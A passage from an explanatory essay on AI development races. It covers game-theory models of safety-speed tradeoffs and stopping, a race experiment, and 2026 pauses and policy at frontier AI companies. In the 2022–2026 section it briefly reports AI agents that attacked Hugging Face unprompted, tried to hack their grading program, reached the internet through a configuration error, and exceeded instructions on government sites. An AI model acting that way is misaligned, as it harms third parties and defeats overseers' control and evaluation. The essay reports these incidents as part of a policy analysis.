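Few of the technologies in those datasets threatened to destroy the country that adopted them. If a technology might ruin everyone, including its first developer, "develop or die" becomes less useful as advice, because developing it may be as dangerous as refusing to. Researchers have modelled this situation mainly with advanced artificial intelligence in mind, asking how much danger racers will accept and when they can stop.

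### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, begin with a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster.

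A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose five teams with an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2 don't know any team's capability, including their own. They all choose the same safety, *s*, so each wins one time in five. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005 (0.01 divided by *µ*). Winning is worth *s* more to it than losing to a rival, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.005*s*. But the cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the one case in five that the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.002. The two effects are equal when *s* is 0.4, so every team settles on that safety, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time.

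The table gives the chance of disaster for this and other cases, all with a *µ* of 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every case in the table. It can reduce the danger, however, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With a *µ* of 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

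Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms from a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. They also find that above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they would lose on average by achieving it. So the fact that firms are racing does not show that they would gain from succeeding.

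Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in the 2013 model because the strongest team, once it knows its lead, takes only as many precautions as that lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A team that is at least 1 ahead chooses complete safety, but with two teams and a *µ* of 2 this happens in only a quarter of races.

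Secrecy does not always reduce the risk. With two teams, and with both *µ* and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% if teams know no one's capability, including their own, 67% if they know everyone's, and 78% if they know only their own. In a model of states racing to develop a dangerous military technology, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners when they discover they are close.

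### When two firms stop

Teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once and cannot call off the race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let them stop, partly to explain why AI company heads who say they would welcome a joint pause find it hard to arrange one. Two firms advance at the same speed until each stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger depends only on how far the leading firm has got. It comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so once both firms stop, they are safe and keep earning.

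The model measures danger by a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. A constant rate of 0.2 a year means about a 1.7% chance of disaster in a month and 18% in a year. The yearly figure is below 20% because a disaster destroys the industry and so can happen only once.

A firm that earns 100 a year is worth 1,000 at a discount rate of 10%. If another month of development would permanently raise its profit by 1%, that month would add 10 to its value. The firm continues if the month carries a 0.5% chance of disaster, for an expected loss of 5, but stops if the chance is 1.5%, for an expected loss of 15. In general, a firm continues while the proportional growth in its profit exceeds the hazard rate. This calculation includes only the firm's own profits, so if a disaster would also harm other people, the firm will stop later than they would want.

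In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's profit depends on the market's value and the firm's share of it. Suppose the firm's own progress raises the market's value to the firm at a rate of 0.3 a year. If the firm is level with its rival and the rival stands still, the firm also gains customers, which adds another 0.5. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4 a year, so after *t* years it is 0.2 × exp(0.4*t*). The model's formulas then give these stopping points.

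| Stopping point | Years of development | Hazard rate at that point | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best common stopping point for the two firms | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Lower bound | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Upper bound | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

If the firms could bind themselves to stop together, they would stop after one year, when the hazard rate reaches 0.3. Their profits also grow at only 0.3, because neither gains customers while they stay level. But if only one firm stopped then, the other could raise its profit at a rate of 0.8 by continuing, so without a binding agreement they would not both stop that early.

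The lower bound is the point where a firm would stop developing if its rival had made no progress. After 1.9 years, such a firm has 87% of the market and few customers left to win. In an actual race, the last firm still developing has a rival that has made some progress, so it has at least as much reason to continue. This assumes that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress.

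The upper bound is the point at which a firm would stop if it wrongly assumed that its rival would advance no further. Such a firm always expects to win customers by continuing, although its rival keeps pace and its share stays at half. It stops only when the hazard rate is high enough to outweigh the gain it mistakenly expects. Rational firms that can see each other do not go past this point, because beyond it a firm whose rival has stopped wants to stop too. Either firm can therefore stop, knowing that the other will see it and follow.

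This stop is easier to achieve than the agreements described in section 1 because no outside authority has to enforce it. But it may come very late. In this example, if one firm takes the role of stopping first, both continue to the upper bound, by which time a disaster has probably happened. Without competition for customers, both bounds would fall to one year, so competition accounts for the whole increase in the chance of disaster from 22% to 78%.

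The upper bound also depends on the danger ending when development stops. If a finished technology stays dangerous, stopping protects a firm only from additional danger. The firm then compares its profit growth with the yearly increase in the hazard rate divided by the sum of the hazard rate and the discount rate. In the example, this ratio cannot exceed 0.4, while a firm level with its rival expects profit growth of 0.8, so the upper bound disappears. Raising the hazard rate at every level of technology would even prolong the race, because firms that already expect disaster have little future profit to protect.

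Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a firm that stops cannot restart. If it could, its rival would have less reason to trust that it had stopped for good, and the upper bound would no longer apply. The threat to resume could prolong the race, but it could also persuade both firms to stop earlier.

### Slow detection

So far, each firm has known immediately when its rival stops. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns this only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses business to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger continues.

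They illustrate this with a technology so dangerous that both firms would do best to stop immediately. The hazard rate is constant at 1, which gives a 63% chance of disaster within a year. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 a year, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, and the discount rate is 10%.

| Course of events | Value to the firm, in years of its current profit |
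|---|---|
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| It stops and the rival never finds out | 0.7 |
| It stops and the rival finds out after 15 years on average | 1.2 |
| It stops and the rival finds out after 2 years on average | 3.2 |
| It stops and the rival finds out after 1 month on average | 9.1 |
| Both stop immediately | 10 |

If the average delay is longer than 15 years, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, meaning neither firm can do better by changing its plan alone. Stopping together is also an equilibrium, and which one occurs depends on the firms' expectations. With a shorter delay, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, but the only benefit of continuing is the extra profit a firm earns before it learns that its rival has stopped. When firms learn this quickly, the extra profit is small, and they do not go far past the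 upper bound.

The fifteen-year limit is very generous because the technology in the example is extremely dangerous. A less dangerous technology makes racing more attractive, so stopping alone is worthwhile only if the rival finds out sooner. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the limit falls to seven years.

### Three zones of trust

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it learns. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that each firm is either rational or "crazy", meaning that it races until disaster. Trust is the probability each firm assigns to the other being rational. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, there are three zones.

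| Trust | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | They race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| About 9% to 17% | They stop immediately in one equilibrium and never stop in another |
| Above about 17% | They can stop immediately, and the chance that two of them race forever has a limit that falls as trust rises |

In the middle zone, a firm will stop on an agreed date if it expects its rival to do the same, but it will not stop first. In the high zone, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems likely enough to keep racing. The chance that two rational firms race forever in this zone is at most (0.21/r)², where r is the odds that the rival is rational. That limit is 24% if each firm thinks its rival is 30% likely to be rational, and about 4% if each thinks 50%.

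These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the middle zone disappears, and firms race to disaster unless trust exceeds about 38%. A crazy rival won't stop even when trust is high. If each firm has a 50% chance of being crazy, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the two is, and the disaster then happens even if the other firm stops.

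Faster detection does not always help when trust is low. It makes stopping first safer, since a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also tempts each firm to ignore an agreed date and keep developing until it has proof that the other has stopped. When trust is about 8%, firms can keep to an agreed date if the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 years. With shorter delays, waiting for proof becomes too attractive and the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months.

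Apart from this case, transparency helps firms stop in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas it often raises the danger in the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues. The difference lies in what competitors learn about each other. Teams in the 2013 model learn how capable their rivals are, and can respond only by changing their precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms already know how far their rivals could have got, so they learn only whether a rival has stopped, and they can respond by stopping too. In practice these two kinds of information are hard to separate, because an inspector who confirms that a project has halted will usually also see how advanced it is.

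### An experiment with two-player races

The models assume that people calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved when they played the role of companies in a race. The researchers recruited 471 people online and paired them, and 340 finished. The main regressions use 338 participants.

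In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps, and Unsafe also paid more in that round whatever the rival did. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players saw each other's choices and progress after every round.

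The table gives a player's expected earnings if both players make the same choice in every round, alongside what people did.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Always Unsafe against a Safe rival | Always Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56% |

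At 60% and 90%, these payoffs resemble those in the dangerous-technology game in section 1, since a player does best by matching a rival who is always Safe or always Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting the data. They expected people to be more cautious at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The results supported neither hypothesis. They added the 10% group later, and people in it chose Unsafe somewhat more often.

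The rules may partly explain why players responded weakly to risk. A player who chose Unsafe just once in nine rounds would beat a rival who always chose Safe, and would face only a 10% chance of a setback even in the group where the maximum risk was 90%.

Exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns the researchers had not predicted, found that people took more risks after a rival did. Controlling for the player's own last choice and position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it (coefficient 0.863). A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then do so about 70% of the time. A more detailed regression gives a multiplier of 1.8 for players who had just chosen Safe themselves. In the preregistered type of regression, which lets each pair have its own general level of risk-taking, the corresponding multiplier is only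 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). People probably do respond to a rival's risk-taking, but how much is uncertain.

The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. In the most detailed regression, being a step further behind multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3, but only for players in pairs where both had just chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds fall slightly with each step behind. The result is also not statistically significant if the regression leaves out first-round choices. In theory, too, laggards do not always take the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models competing states and finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

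The experiment cannot show that competition caused the risk-taking, because nobody developed the technology without a rival. It also gave players no way to stop permanently or make a binding agreement. They could see each other's choices after every round and still chose Unsafe more than half the time, but this does not test Fudenberg and Koh's prediction about visible stops.

The larger difficulty is that the risk in the game was private. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so a player could avoid it by losing. Fernández Domingos and Han found in their own model of the game that at a maximum risk of 90%, starting Safe and then copying the rival is advantageous, partly because staying half a step behind an Unsafe rival avoids the danger altogether. But a firm cannot avoid a disaster that affects everyone by coming second in the race. A game with private risk cannot show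 whether shared risk would make people more reckless, since they would face the danger whether or not they held back, or more careful, since their own choices could harm others.

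## Frontier AI companies and governments, 2022–2026

The companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", AI models are in much the same position as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Their leaders warn that the technology could end in disaster but hesitate to stop alone. The best known are OpenAI, which released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Google DeepMind, and Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work while competitors carried on. If the develop-or-die claim is right, holding back should have hurt them, and there is now a little evidence on whether it did.

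### From conditional promises to pauses

In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on extreme risks, asked AI companies to pause their largest experiments. The leading companies did not pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

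In January 2026 Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would favour a pause if every company joined. Such offers commit a company to little, because a single refusal releases everyone. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a sceptical blog, calls a similar pledge by Anthropic one "that never has to be kept". In February Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. In July employees of many AI companies signed an open letter asking for tools to pace development.

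That month OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, nobody had asked them to, and they also tried to hack the program grading their performance. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. Anthropic also paused some of its training.

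Amodei published his essay in September. AI was now helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thought progress had sped up drastically since the summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with countries such as China.

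OpenAI found another problem on 20 September. One of its research models had used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It also shelved a planned release. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the restart of training to 1 October, 11 days later. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, links the pause to other incidents in which OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions while searching government websites. OpenAI disclosed those incidents only hours before it announced the pause, so they and the configuration error may both have contributed to it.

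On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, from theft. It also wanted to improve the model's alignment, or how well it behaves as its makers intend. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects. The same day, OpenAI's two most senior executives, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

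Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on stronger ones. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment that Anthropic may extend. But a player in the prisoner's dilemma in section 1 would act similarly, asking for a long wait for everyone while accepting only a short one alone.

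### Why Anthropic says it has to stay ahead

Anthropic made the competitive argument to investors in the prospectus for its initial public offering, filed on 26 October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the prospectus as a commitment to bring in evaluators even if rivals don't, but to slow down only if the whole industry does. On his reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If so, its business plan depends on a process that Amodei wants the law to limit. David Hsu, a business professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says the company is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that safety could fall behind.

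*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) gives another reason for staying at the front. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's precautions because recruits and customers value them. He thinks this works better if Anthropic leads, though he concedes that leading also speeds up the field.

In a second post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic is drawing others into both races at once and could still set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that an example set from second place has some effect. That weakens the argument that Anthropic has to lead, but not the argument that it has to stay close to the leaders.

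### What governments have done

President Trump refused to slow the industry. Condon reports that in September he said critics wanted to stop American progress because the country was "leading China by a lot". Amodei, by contrast, thinks this lead gives American companies room to slow down.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei says it supports steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so companies have little assurance that their rivals will comply.

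The United States also began talks with China. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods of testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nothing he described would limit how fast either country develops AI.

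China's aims are harder to determine. A 2017 government plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and a 2025 plan called AI Plus concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The first plan shows an ambition to lead, but neither shows whether Chinese leaders are racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or would continue if the United States slowed down.

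### Whether slowing down would hand China the lead

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case against slowing down. In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. He also thought a close race would be the most dangerous kind, because each side would abandon caution for fear of the other. A long lead, in his view, would give the leader time for precautions, as it does in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues.

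In a paper that imagines two futures for 2028, Anthropic makes the related argument that democracies must stay ahead in AI to shape its rules, and that their large advantage in computing power lets them stay ahead if they don't squander it. Strict controls on exports to China, which Amodei supports, would also serve Anthropic's commercial interests by holding back Chinese companies that undercut its prices, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

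In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than shown it. He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy, engineers and allies also matter. And if AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. These objections are strong if the lead is a few months in chatbots, but weaker if it is in the sort of technology Aschenbrenner imagines, which nobody has built yet.

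Other critics worry about the effect of the argument itself. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race could help start one. As in the security dilemma in section 1, each side would speed up because of what it heard about the other.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that several people in Washington told her the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down later. None of them could say how far ahead would be enough. Evaluations had put Chinese models behind American ones throughout the past year, yet commentators kept describing China as catching up or even winning. She thinks they mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. If no lead feels large enough, "get ahead first" can always be used as an argument against regulation. Some of the proposed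 ways to get ahead, such as recursive self-improvement, are also among the things people want to slow down.

Qian's argument explains why Americans may overestimate the threat, but the threat could still be partly real. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety research, but most estimates of the American lead are shorter than that. OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for customers if nobody mentioned China, so talk about China is not the only cause of the race.

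### How China's speed depends on America's

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that, contrary to the usual warning, Chinese companies would not keep the same pace if American ones slowed down. It compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. They train their models on the outputs of American ones, use methods that American companies have already proved, and sometimes obtain secrets. The article puts China 6 to 7 months behind, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages.

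Suppose Chinese companies gain six months of progress by following American companies, and the American companies start holding each finished model for an extra six months before release. The Chinese companies would then wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap may hardly change. Such a delay wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities, though, because the American companies could keep building in the meantime.

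Limits on computing power would slow that growth. According to the article, the United States would then probably lose some, but not all, of its lead. Each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. If a step takes ten times as much, for example, a company that gives up half its computing power loses only about 0.3 of a step.

This is a good reason to doubt that an American slowdown would simply hand over the lead, but it applies best to modest slowdowns. A follower that has almost caught up has little left to copy and must make its own advances, probably more slowly. It will still pass the leader if the leader stops for long enough.

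Lifland (2026) also disagrees with Amodei about the length of the slowdown, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused a deal, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

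China might not believe that the United States had paused AI development, just as Soviet scientists did not believe Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. China would probably need some way to check that American companies had stopped.

### How long a lead lasts

| Lead | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One leading American company over the next | Rarely more than a few months | Amodei |
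| Closed models over open ones | About 4 months | Epoch AI, a research institute |
| American models over Chinese ones | 6–7 months | ChinaTalk |
| American models over Chinese ones | Rarely more than 6–12 months | Amodei |

Open models are ones that anybody can download and run. The estimate for them comes from Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which cites Epoch. It is hard to reconcile with the estimates for China, because Chinese companies make some of the best open models. The researchers are probably measuring different things, but all of the estimated leads are shorter than about a year.

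Yeni Şafak also reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long. In the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed customers while several of Anthropic's models disappointed them. Because leads are short, a company that falls a few months behind can still catch up.

### What the pauses cost

Anthropic's prospectus reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Bloomberg reported $16.8 billion for the third quarter, which is less certain because it is not in the prospectus. Combining Bloomberg's figure with the growth rates that Yeni Şafak reports gives approximate revenue for each quarter.

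| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 145% |
| Third (unconfirmed) | $16.8 billion | 45% |

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply after its longest delay, in which it held back a model called Mythos from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the delay probably lost the company "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. If he is right, restraint did set Anthropic back somewhat against its competitors. But he was defending Anthropic's record and had reason to stress the sacrifice. Thezvi attributes the slower growth to other causes, including unpopular models, customers' concerns about data retention, and strong competition from OpenAI, which had paused some of its own training during the same quarter.

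Customers can switch quickly. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models' share of text traffic rose from 13% in April to more than half in August. But Anthropic's share of spending there fell far less than its share of traffic, and was still nearly two-thirds.

Anthropic's share price is poor evidence for or against "develop or die". It rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay in pretraining, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the news was not new to investors. According to Tech Trenches, the shares were up only about 7% that morning, and funds tracking a major index had to buy them at the close.

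The blogger also points out that Anthropic kept launching products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November. The delayed model would not have reached customers for some time, so the delay is very unlikely to have reduced sales yet. No one outside the company saw the original schedule, but the blogger still believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

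### Weeks and years

Six weeks is a substantial part of a lead of a few months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay forgoes about as much progress as a twelve-week delay did then. Still, a company can delay this long and remain near the front.

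A year-long halt would be different. Suppose one company is 3 months ahead of its nearest American rival, 4 months ahead of the best open models and 6.5 months ahead of Chinese models, and it stops completely while everyone else continues at the same speed.

| Length of halt | Nearest American rival | Best open models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.6 months ahead | 2.6 months ahead | 5.1 months ahead |
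| Six months | 3 months behind | 2 months behind | 0.5 months ahead |
| One year | 9 months behind | 8 months behind | 5.5 months behind |
| Two years | 21 months behind | 20 months behind | 17.5 months behind |

After a year, the company would be selling a model worse than one its customers could download. The table probably overstates the damage, because rivals would have less to copy from the company, and the company could copy from them when it restarted. But nothing that happened in 2026 came close to testing this kind of halt.

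More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so the company has little experience of relying on older models for most of its revenue. Six months without a release would not necessarily cost it 80% of its revenue, since many customers had presumably moved from an older Claude to a newer one.

A long halt could also eliminate Anthropic rather than only displace it, because the company might no longer be able to afford the computing power it has committed to buy. Yeni Şafak puts these commitments at $417 billion or more. One agreement, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, is due to cost about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, or $37 billion a year, which is more than half of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Thezvi says the company has $131 billion on hand, enough to cover that agreement alone for about three and a half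 years. Anthropic could therefore survive one bad year, but several might ruin it, much as old obligations weighed on Kodak.

### The conditions for companies

Companies come close to meeting all five conditions. A better model gives a company a large but short advantage in sales, because rivals will have something similar within months. Companies also compete for the same customers, so they meet the condition of hostile use.

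Companies have some protection from competitors besides developing more powerful AI. Anthropic has cash, loyal customers and a reputation for safety that helps it recruit, and a company that falls behind can copy the leaders. These advantages would help a company through a delay of weeks or a few months, but probably not through years of abstaining from development.

The lack of an agreement is the easiest condition to change, because one government has authority over all the leading American companies. If the law made them all wait 60 to 90 days, none would lose its domestic rank by waiting. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without the government's support. Trump has shown little interest, though Lotz reports that calls for restrictions are growing, with the balance of power in Washington about to change.

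Companies would also need to know whether their rivals were complying. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, stopping is much safer when a rival learns of it quickly. Embedded evaluators could confirm that a company had stopped, but they are only beginning this work. METR and another group, Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems but had not verified the company's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

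### The conditions for states

The "develop or die" claim is less certain for the United States and China than for the companies. China is close behind, so the condition that a rival will get the technology largely holds. The size of the advantage is disputed, for the reasons Bauschard gives. Hostile use is also uncertain, because a Chinese lead would not by itself show that China intended to attack or coerce the United States.

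The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which should deter an attack on either country unless AI makes those weapons vulnerable. Smaller countries have less protection. Most already depend on models from American or Chinese companies, so their practical concern is who will sell to them and on what terms.

The two governments have agreed to talk, which Britain and Germany failed to do for long periods of their battleship race, but they have not agreed to limit AI development. The planned channel would let either government warn the other about a serious incident, but it would not let them check whether the other had stopped training a model.
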